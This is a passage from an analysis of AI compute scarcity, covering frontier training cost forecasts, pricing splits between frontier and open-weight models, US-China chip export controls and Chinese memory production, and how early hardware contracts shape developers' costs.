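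That arrangement might not last where electricity is scarce. A Rubin chip reads 2.2 times as much data per watt as an H100. Matsuoka calculates that once customers pay more than about 11 cents per petabyte, an owner with limited power earns more by replacing its H100s with Rubin chips, if it can get them at normal prices.

How busy a chip is can matter more than its age. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how many requests came in.

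### What would training cost in 2030?

Matsuoka's forecast for frontier training starts with a $1.5 billion run in 2026. He assumes that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of each calculation falls by 25 percent a year, or by only 10 percent if the memory shortage continues. Over four years:

- $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ ≈ $18 billion
- $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)⁴ ≈ $38 billion

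He expects the cost of matching the previous frontier to fall by 40 percent a year, from $40 million in 2026 to about $5 million in 2030. In 2026, a frontier run costs about 40 times as much as a run that matches the previous frontier, and in 2030 it would cost 3,600 to 7,400 times as much.

The frontier figure depends heavily on how fast training compute grows:

| Yearly growth in training compute | 2030 cost if calculations get 25% cheaper a year | 2030 cost if they get 10% cheaper |
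|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | $18 billion | $38 billion |
| 3× | $38 billion | $80 billion |
| 5× | $300 billion | $620 billion |

Fivefold annual growth matches Epoch AI's trend since 2020, but few companies could pay $300 billion for one run. Growth of 2.5-fold is closer to the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which was a little under threefold a year. Matsuoka's starting figure may also be too high. At 40 percent of rated speed and $1.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, Astra's final run would have cost about $560 million. He may have meant to include more than the final run, but starting from $560 million would cut his 2030 range to between $7 billion and $14 billion.

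The $5 million figure covers distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and reinforcement learning. It leaves out the most expensive part, which is training the open-weight model that followers start from. Such models are large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. If the companies that train these models stopped giving them away, followers would have to pay for far more than distillation and reinforcement learning.

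### Matsuoka's five scenarios

Matsuoka describes five possible outcomes for the years to 2030:

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Landlord Oligopoly | 25% | Owners of old chips set the price of ordinary AI, and frontier developers rent from them |
| Commoditization Crash | 25% | Demand grows too slowly or cheap models pull frontier prices down, and owners of expensive chips take heavy losses |
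| Jevons Absorption | 20% | Use of AI grows at least 2.5-fold a year, enough to keep all the new chips busy |
| System-Layer Re-differentiation | 18% | Frontier prices hold, while profits move to systems that choose and coordinate models |
| Geopolitical Bifurcation | 12% | Export controls spread to AI models and divide the market between blocs |

The probabilities are Matsuoka's own judgement, and they changed a good deal as he revised the paper. His probability for the crash rose from 15 percent to 30, then fell to 25. He discloses that Claude helped write the paper, that ChatGPT's comments led him to temper the probabilities, and that both are made by companies whose prospects he was analysing.

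The margin between a boom and a crash is narrow. Matsuoka calculates that new data centres can pay for themselves if the number of tokens people use doubles every year for four years. Public figures in mid-2026 showed growth of four- to sevenfold. He lowers this to two- or threefold, because some of the growth came from AI summaries that users never asked for, from prices set below cost and from agents rereading the same text.

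His scenarios give only moderate support to a lasting luxury tier. He says explicitly that frontier developers keep their higher prices in the last three scenarios, which have a combined probability of 50 percent. In the crash scenario, customers may switch to cheap models so readily that frontier prices collapse.

### Are frontier prices holding?

So far, the industry is dividing this way. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, Anthropic earned about 42 percent of the revenue in late May from 11 percent of the tokens, so its average token sold for about six times as much as other companies' tokens. Tunguz reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, while OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent.

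Customers are also moving ordinary work to cheaper models. According to Matsuoka, models priced below $1 per million input tokens received 18 percent of OpenRouter's requests in January and 41 percent by June. Tunguz quotes the crypto exchange Coinbase as saying that sending suitable work to cheaper models had in some cases kept its costs roughly flat while its use of AI grew. Lindy, which sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and said performance improved on many tasks.

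OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models, because the service is designed for switching. Large companies that buy directly from a developer may switch more slowly.

### Does expensive compute favour the best model?

Some economists would expect a shortage to push buyers towards the best model. Under the Alchian-Allen effect, adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a mediocre one makes the good one relatively cheaper. If a $2 apple and a $1 apple each incur a $1 tariff, the better apple goes from twice the price of the other to one and a half times.

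Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the March podcast interview, suggested that expensive chips could have the same effect, because customers who already have to pay a lot for compute might pay a little more for the best model.

Whether this works depends on how much compute each model uses. Suppose a million tokens cost $2.50 from one model and $4 from a better one, and compute becomes 50 percent more expensive:

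| Compute in the old prices | New prices | Price ratio | Price difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 in each | $3.50 and $5.00 | 1.6 → 1.4 | $1.50 → $1.50 |
| $1.25 and $2 | $3.13 and $5.00 | 1.6 → 1.6 | $1.50 → $1.88 |
| $0.50 and $2 | $2.75 and $5.00 | 1.6 → 1.8 | $1.50 → $2.25 |

When compute gets more expensive, the better model becomes relatively cheaper only if compute makes up a smaller share of its price than of the weaker model's. This is the case when both models use the same amount of compute. If the better model uses more compute in proportion to its higher price, the relative price stays the same, and if it uses even more than that, it becomes relatively more expensive.

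Dylan Patel agreed with his host, but the effect doesn't occur in his example. He supposed that an H100 could produce either one million tokens an hour from Anthropic's Opus or two million from its smaller model, Sonnet. If the rent rises from $2 to $3 an hour, the compute cost of a million tokens rises from $2 to $3 for Opus and from $1 to $1.50 for Sonnet. Opus still costs twice as much, and the dollar difference has grown.

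Actual prices fit the theory better than his example does. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about a sixth of its revenue or less on serving customers, if its compute costs were split the same way in both quarters of the half-year. Matsuoka reports that large cloud companies earn operating margins above 33 percent on open-weight models, so their costs could be as much as two thirds of the price. If compute became 50 percent more expensive and sellers passed on only the increase, frontier prices would rise by about 8 percent and open-weight prices by up to 33 percent.

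But a company that wants a task done as cheaply as possible cares about the difference in dollars, not the ratio. For example, on a private set of coding tasks, Amazon (2026) found that its new open-weight model, Ergo, succeeded 65.4 percent of the time at $1.41 a task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 85.3 percent of the time. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's, so Opus costs about $14 a task.

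Opus costs about $12.70 more per task and avoids one failure in every five tasks, so it is worth the money only if a failure costs more than about $64 to fix. If both prices rose by half, that threshold would rise to $96. Even with the increases of 8 and 33 percent, it would rise slightly, to $67. More expensive compute therefore makes the cheaper model the better choice for more tasks.

People's time is the fixed cost that favours the best model. If an engineer has to spend an hour checking the work whichever model did it, a few dollars of extra compute matter less. This would also explain why customers in well-paid professions stay with the best models, whether or not chips are scarce.

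### How far behind are open-weight models?

If the split is widening, cheap models should be taking longer to match the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months, or 7 points on its capabilities index. For the first five months of 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points. That increase is too small to attribute to memory prices.

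*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found no steady increase in the lag either. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between its release and the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind.

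Followers have also become faster at copying new kinds of model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model but only about 5 to 6 months to match the models that began the current era of coding agents. The paper describes the catch-up time as halving with each era, although three eras are too few to establish a trend. These figures also measure the time to match the *first* model of each era, and the frontier had advanced by then.

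Open models lag further behind on tests that developers can't easily train for. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 on private ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for security work, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

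Amazon's results for Ergo show the same pattern within one set of models:

| Success rate | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding test (DeepSWE) | 74% | 78% | 71% | 75% | 60% |
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65% | 59% | 85% | 79% | 41% |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 21% | 13% | 60% | 73% | 6% |

On the public test, both open-weight models beat Opus 5.5. On very long tasks, Fable 5.2 succeeded three and a half times as often as Ergo. Amazon designed both Ergo and the private tests, which may help explain Ergo's lead over Kimi on those tests. But that bias would make the gap between Ergo and the closed models look smaller than it is.

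Open-weight models also appear weaker in everyday use. The newsletter Interconnects finds them less reliable with long contexts and says users have to restart their agents more often. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher in their comparison.

The cheaper models are behind the frontier on long tasks, but they are still improving. Ergo did much better than Opus 4.8, a model from the previous closed generation, on every test, including the longest tasks, so the table doesn't show a permanent split between the two tiers.

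The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open-weight models reached a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. With closed models' horizons doubling every 5.5 months, that lag meant closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, the same lag means tasks 2.3 times as long. Customers who need the longest tasks done would then have more reason to pay frontier prices.

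### Cheap models from expensive developers

The second tier does not belong only to open-weight developers or companies short of chips. In November 2026 Meta released Muse Ember, a small closed model for work that agents repeat all day, such as extracting data and calling other software, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares it with other models on a broad index of tests:

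| | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 33 | $0.60 |

The division between expensive and cheap models exists within companies' product ranges at least as much as between companies. One company sells both Muse Wonder and Muse Ember, though Wonder costs about 50 times as much and scores 8 points higher. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell small models alongside their flagships. A customer can use both tiers on one task by giving the hard parts to an expensive model and the routine parts to a cheap one.

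Muse Ember scores higher than DeepSeek's small model at about a quarter of the cost per task, which also weakens the idea that open-weight models on old chips will dominate the mass market. Meta may be selling it at a low margin to win customers, but it is rich enough to do that for a long time.

Some companies fit neither tier. Matsuoka called Meta and xAI "former AI labs" in July because they had started renting out computing power, yet Meta released Muse Wonder three months later. In October the French company Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. It succeeded on 39 percent of Amazon's private coding tasks, well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. These companies can still afford to train large models without leading the field, which suggests that scarcity has not yet closed the frontier to all but a few.

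### Are researchers losing access?

University researchers are more exposed than companies because they can't pass higher costs on to customers. CNAS warned in May that rising chip prices could push them out of foundational AI research. It compared the $30 million that Congress approved for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers computing power, with hyperscalers' planned capital spending of about $690 billion, which is 23,000 times as much.

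$30 million would rent about 1,300 to 1,600 H100s for a year at April's prices, compared with 1,800 to 2,400 at October 2025 prices. The price rise cut the number of chips researchers could rent with the same money by more than a quarter. But even at the old prices, the whole programme could have rented only about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Scarcity has made it even harder for researchers to train large models, which many already couldn't afford to do. Open-weight models partly help, because researchers can study or adapt them without paying to train one. They don't help with questions about training itself, such as whether a method that works in a small training run still works in a very large one. CNAS gives no figures for projects that researchers have cancelled or reduced, so the harm to research is plausible but hard to measure.

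### Would the division exist without a shortage?

Developers released cheaper versions of frontier models before the shortage. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, both released before the end of 2024, to make GPT-4's abilities cheaper and faster. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller version of its o3 reasoning model, in January 2025. High-bandwidth memory became the main constraint only later that year. Developers would offer cheap models even if chips were plentiful, because many customer requests don't need the best model.

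Matsuoka's own figures suggest that scarcity plays a secondary part. The ratio of the cost of a frontier run to the cost of copying the previous frontier grows about a hundredfold by 2030 even if memory prices return to normal in 2028, and about two hundredfold if the shortage lasts. Most of the increase comes from frontier developers choosing to train with more compute and from copying getting cheaper.

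Scarcity could widen the division more directly. Followers need chips for their own experiments and large base models, and richer companies can outbid them. Frontier developers can also give their scarce compute to the customers who pay most. But scarcity also gives customers a reason to try cheaper models, and the revenue helps followers pay for their next models.

Distillation limits how far followers can fall behind, as long as frontier developers keep selling access to their best models. But developers might keep those models to themselves for safety reasons. Followers could then no longer copy them, and the gap could widen no matter how many chips followers had.

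## Are the United States and China moving onto separate hardware?

The United States and China are starting to move onto separate AI hardware, but the split is far from complete. American export controls and Chinese import limits both push Chinese developers towards domestic chips. China can't yet make enough of them, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so its developers still depend partly on foreign chips that they import, smuggle or rent abroad.

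### What the export controls block

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the limits since. The controls also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so TSMC can't freely make AI chips for Huawei, China's leading designer. Chip manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. In November 2026 the US government made that presumption harder to overcome, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American law firm's note to clients.

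The controls on HBM came in December 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to Chinese customers that month could have supplied about 875,000 of these chips. Once Chinese companies use up their stockpiles, they need domestic HBM or smuggled supplies.

### Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200

The US government still bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but in January 2026 it began case-by-case reviews of applications to export the older H200. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and put a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

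Beijing then became the main obstacle. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

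By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Two days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen but did not resolve the disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

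The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. At $25,000 each, that many chips would cost $15 billion, and $2.4 billion would buy only about 96,000. Nvidia may not have booked most of the stored chips as sales that quarter, or the reported number of chips may be too high.

### Renting chips abroad is getting harder

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, acted to close this route in November. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements".

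Since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the limit is equal to about 760 H100s:

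12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several connected sites. A company could still do small experiments on 760 H100s, but frontier training uses hundreds of thousands of chips. Operators that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It also formally ended most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a category of controls on AI model weights (the parameters of a trained model).

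These restrictions will be hard to enforce. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. Several bills in the Senate would go further, for example by requiring the government to track exported chips.

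### Tariffs could make American data centres more expensive

American trade policy could also raise memory prices at home. In early December the US Trade Representative proposed considering extra duties of up to 25 percent on South Korean products, on the grounds that Korea had built too much manufacturing capacity. The office said in its notice that two Korean companies had over 70 percent of the world's DRAM market. Trump separately threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies that don't build factories in the United States, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*.

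If memory makes up 30 to 47 percent of a cloud company's capital spending and sellers pass on a 25 percent duty in full, the company's capital costs rise by 7.5 to 12 percent. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because the proposal allows for exemptions and existing trade deals, and much Korean memory reaches the United States inside chips and servers assembled elsewhere.

Efforts to limit Chinese production can also conflict with efforts to build factories in America. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, dropped a $45 billion plan for two NAND plants in New York after SK Hynix struggled to get American permission to send more equipment to its factory in Dalian, China. The company had expected sales from Dalian to help pay for the New York plants. SK Hynix is still building a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, but it won't start mass production until the second half of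 2029.

### How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, for new logic dies. SMIC has no EUV machines, because ASML has never been allowed to sell them to China. Instead, SMIC prints fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so SMIC gets fewer working dies from its factories than TSMC would.

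Memory has been an even tighter limit. SemiAnalysis concluded in earlier research that HBM was the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips, since Huawei had stockpiled logic dies, some of them from TSMC. China's main hope for domestic HBM is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. CXMT already has a lot of factory capacity. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect it to reach about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, not far behind Micron's 385,000. But very little of that makes HBM:

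| | CXMT's HBM capacity at year-end, wafers a month | HBM wafers over the year, if capacity rises steadily | Rubin systems those wafers could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 210,000 | 1.2 gigawatts |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 510,000 | 3.0 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 930,000 | 5.5 gigawatts |

The last column uses Patel's estimate that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs 170,000 DRAM wafers. SemiAnalysis expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, which indicates the size of the shortfall. The comparison is rough because Patel's figure may include ordinary DRAM, in which case the same number of HBM wafers would supply more chips, but CXMT gets less memory from each wafer than its rivals do.

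CXMT's output reflects that disadvantage. In 2025 it had 11 to 13 percent of the world's DRAM capacity but shipped only 9 percent of the bits, so each of its wafers produced roughly a fifth to a third less memory than the industry average. The true gap is probably wider, because the Korean makers and Micron devote more of their wafers to HBM, which holds fewer bits per wafer. Wang and his co-authors also estimate that CXMT spends over 30 percent more per bit to make DDR5 than the three leaders do.

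The shortfall has a commercial cause as well as a technical one. Ordinary DRAM has been so profitable that CXMT earned an operating margin of about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so it has little financial reason to switch wafers to HBM. The forecast in the table assumes that the Chinese government will press CXMT to do so.

### Does China's LineShine supercomputer escape the world memory price?

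LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, ranked first in the TOP500 in June 2026. Matsuoka sees it as evidence of a complete Chinese hardware supply chain. The machine's LX2 processors combine ordinary computing cores with units for the matrix calculations used in AI. Matsuoka argues that their HBM is made in China, and that this puts Chinese costs "outside the global memory-price crisis entirely".

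The origin of the HBM is uncertain. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, describes the system in technical detail but says the processor's manufacturer and production process "are not stated", and doesn't identify who made the memory. Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* describes the system as built entirely from Chinese chips but doesn't name an HBM supplier either.

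LineShine is also too small to settle the question. Each LX2 processor has eight HBM stacks, according to *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026), a paper on simulations run on the machine. LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, so it needs about 363,000 stacks. That is 5 percent of what Samsung shipped to China in December 2024, so an imported stockpile could have covered it.

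But CXMT could also have made the stacks, though this is unproven. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relays a report that CXMT had started producing HBM2, an older generation. If each wafer gave 30 working stacks, CXMT would have needed about 12,000 wafers, less than three months of its HBM capacity at the end of 2025.

The claim about prices is weaker, because Chinese memory was following the world price closely. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT's DRAM sold for only 5 to 10 percent less than its rivals'. Its average price had risen 63, 68 and 57 percent in three consecutive quarters, to 4.3 times its starting level.

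LineShine also contains about 11.5 million gigabytes of ordinary DDR5, eight times as much as its HBM. At the world average DRAM price, it would have cost about $40 million in the third quarter of 2025 and over $170 million a year later. Beijing could order CXMT to sell memory cheaply to chosen customers, but CXMT would lose the profit from selling it to others, and memory would remain just as scarce.

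LineShine is small by the standards of frontier AI. Its peak speed of about 40 billion billion 8-bit operations a second matches that of roughly 20,000 H100s, or about 1 percent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with about 1.45 for an actual H100. Matsuoka himself says the machine doesn't yet show that China can run AI more cheaply.

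LineShine's LX2 processor uses the widely adopted Arm instruction set, and LineShine's libraries work with PyTorch, the standard tool for building AI models. Developers can therefore move at least some programs between the two countries' machines, so LineShine does not show that software is splitting along with hardware.

### Why a large compute gap can mean a short lag

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, according to the shares that Bogaart and colleagues reported. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so those shares imply about 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China. China's total, which many companies share, was only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, which narrows the gap.

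The best Chinese models are only about two months behind by Raschka's measure, though open-weight models in general trail by 8 to 10 months on private tests.

A large gap in compute can coexist with a lag of months because the frontier moves so quickly. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much effective compute, and that effective compute grows *G*-fold a year. The follower is then where the leader was this many years ago:

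lag = ln *R* ÷ ln *G*

If both sides have equally good methods, *R* is just the gap in training compute:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag with a 7-fold gap | Lag with a 20-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (training compute alone) | 15 months | 22 months |
| 15× (methods also improve 3×) | 9 months | 13 months |
| 50× (methods also improve 10×) | 6 months | 9 months |

These lags are close to those on private tests. Chinese developers may do better on public tests because of distillation and practice on well-known benchmarks. Z.ai and MiniMax also put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs than OpenAI did.

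A short lag doesn't make up for the missing chips, however. A developer needs only one successful training run to have a competitive model, but serving each additional customer takes more compute. With a seventh of the hardware, China could run only about a seventh as many copies of an equally demanding model. It would also be able to run fewer experiments, making it harder to discover new methods before American developers do.

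### Would slower progress help China?

Patel argues that fast AI progress would favor the United States, because its companies already have most of the chips. Slow progress, in Patel's view, would give China time to build a complete supply chain of its own and eventually produce more than its rivals.

Patel's account of the chip market helps explain the first half of the argument. Developers with the best models can earn revenue quickly and use it to outbid others for compute. Companies that signed five-year contracts before prices rose have also locked in cheap hardware. These early advantages are worth more if AI becomes valuable quickly.

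The second half depends on growth rates. China's compute can catch up only if it grows faster than America's for long enough. Wang and colleagues' forecast for CXMT implies that its HBM capacity will grow 2.7-fold a year on average from 2025 to 2028. But most of that comes from a sixfold jump in 2026, and growth then falls to about 1.8-fold a year. If China's compute grew at either rate, closing a sevenfold gap would take:

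| Yearly growth in American compute | If Chinese compute grows 2.7× a year | If Chinese compute grows 1.8× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 25 years | never |
| 2× | 6.5 years | never |
| 1.5× | 3.3 years | 11 years |

A hardware slowdown in the United States could therefore erode its lead in compute, but only if China avoids a similar slowdown. That condition is the weakest part of Patel's argument, because a complete Chinese supply chain would need competitive lithography machines as well as memory, and ASML took decades to develop its machines. One of the Senate bills would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, which could slow China further.

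### Is each chip sold to China one fewer for American companies?

CNAS argues that, as long as chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied companies. Its best evidence is that in March 2026, after uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips. OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered those chips. "Nvidia has to move on to what it can achieve with certainty," a person familiar with the decision said.

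This is good evidence that sales to China compete with sales to American companies. CNAS also points out a problem with the H200 rule, which requires exporters to certify that their shipments won't divert capacity from the American market. Both kinds of chip use TSMC wafers, HBM and advanced packaging, so it is hard to see how any exporter could credibly promise that.

H200s and newer chips don't trade off one for one, because an H200 has about half as much HBM as a B300. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong contain enough memory for about 294,000 B300s. The H200 also uses an older TSMC process than Rubin, so TSMC has to convert equipment before it can use that capacity for newer chips. Refusing to export a finished H200 frees no factory capacity, so it helps American companies only if Nvidia sells the chip to them instead.

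The chips in Hong Kong would add about 30 percent to the stock of AI compute that China had at the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in the latest year on record, it would gain about 32 million H100-equivalents, and the chips in Hong Kong would be less than 2 percent of that gain. The case for blocking such sales therefore depends much more on China's gain than on American companies' loss.

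The strongest argument for limited exports is that, although they use scarce capacity, they keep China dependent on American hardware. Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to buy Huawei's, which leaves Huawei with less revenue and fewer customers to help improve its products. CNAS answers that Beijing is already spending billions on domestic chips and that buying hardware doesn't tie a country to it permanently.

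Beijing's behaviour supports both sides. It has restricted H200 imports even though Chinese companies are short of compute, which suggests it sees foreign chips as a threat to its domestic industry. But if Beijing can turn away 600,000 chips, Washington can't make China dependent just by offering to sell them. Beijing can let in enough to relieve its worst shortages and keep the rest of the market for Chinese chipmakers.

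## Who is best placed under each outcome?

Nvidia and Google are the best-placed companies while hardware stays scarce, because they have reserved so much of it. A glut would make those reservations a burden and help buyers that have promised to buy very little, such as start-ups and universities.

### Who has reserved the supply?

The large memory makers have committed up to 70 percent of their capacity under agreements lasting three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). Buyers without such an agreement share what is left, so they bear most of any shortfall. If 70 percent is committed, factories make 10 percent less than planned, and contract customers still get everything they ordered, the other buyers lose a third of their supply.

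The largest technology companies have also signed purchase commitments, which are promises to pay for equipment not yet delivered. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that these stay off a company's balance sheet until delivery, and that Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon count them differently. In August, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's commitments at $811 billion and Apple's at $57 billion.

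Other totals cover different companies and contracts. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley counted $1.7 trillion at five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom. The hyperscalers had promised another $1.1 trillion for data-centre leases that had not yet begun. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports a Bloomberg count that covers only four companies but includes leases.

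Alphabet's commitments have grown fastest. By Morgan Stanley's count, they rose from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion by mid-2026. About $475 billion of that came in a single quarter, and Alphabet's filings link it to long-term supply agreements (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the October filing lists $1.08 trillion, some of it due after 2031. The figures may not all cover the same contracts, but $1.08 trillion is more than five times what Alphabet plans to invest in 2026.

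Nvidia has the largest claim on logic wafers. SemiAnalysis expects it to have over 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. SemiAnalysis also expects AI as a whole to use 86 percent of the 3-nanometre total, which would leave about 16 percent for Google, Amazon, AMD and every other designer of AI chips.

Patel says Nvidia got so many of TSMC's wafers because it asked first. It was willing to sign orders it could not cancel, while Google and Amazon were slower to order and some of their chips ran late. TSMC also checked with other suppliers and found that Nvidia had already secured memory and circuit boards to go with the wafers.

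TSMC prefers customers whose demand grows steadily, so Amazon finds it easier to get wafers for its Graviton central processors than for its Trainium AI chips.

### How does an early contract become a cost advantage?

An H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, and a cloud company might once have rented it out for $1.90. By March 2026, Patel had seen AI developers agree to pay as much as $2.40 for two or three years. A developer with an old five-year contract at $1.90 could run the same model on the same chip for 50 cents an hour less than one paying $2.40. The cloud company forgoes that 50 cents because it can't raise the rent until the contract ends.

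This advantage fades quickly if the developer keeps growing, because it has to rent new chips at the new price. Suppose old contracts cost $10 billion a year for each gigawatt and new ones cost $13 billion:

| | Share of compute under old contracts | Saving compared with a rival paying only new prices |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 100% | 23% |
| After compute triples | 33% | 8% |
| After it triples again | 11% | 3% |

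Old contracts are most valuable if growth slows while prices stay high. A contract for future deliveries, such as Nvidia's wafer orders, can keep its value longer because it also covers some of the growth.

Anthropic's experience shows the risk of buying compute late. It was cautious about signing contracts in 2025, when OpenAI was making deals that many investors doubted it could pay for. OpenAI then raised the money, while Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its supply of compute.

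In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its longer contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

At 48 cents, Anthropic's compute bill would have been about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. If the price of short-term compute explains the whole difference, that compute cost about 50 percent more than it would have under long contracts. The premium could be smaller if Anthropic also did more research, or larger if its models became cheaper to run.

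Anthropic's caution was still reasonable when it made the decision. If its revenue had grown more slowly, long contracts could have bankrupted it.

### Google sold chips it later needed

According to Patel, Google raised its planned TPU production several times within six weeks early in the third quarter of 2025 and had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, which bought about a million TPU v7 chips. The two main people on Anthropic's compute team had come from Google, and Patel thinks they saw how valuable the chips would become before Google's management did.

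Google's Nano Banana image model and Gemini 3 then brought in many new users, and Google asked TSMC for more wafers. TSMC was sold out and could offer only 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. According to Patel, people at DeepMind reacted to the sale with "This is insane. Why did we do this?"

A million chips is a third of what analysts later expected Google to make in 2026. An extra 5 to 10 percent of that year's production would be only 150,000 to 300,000 chips.

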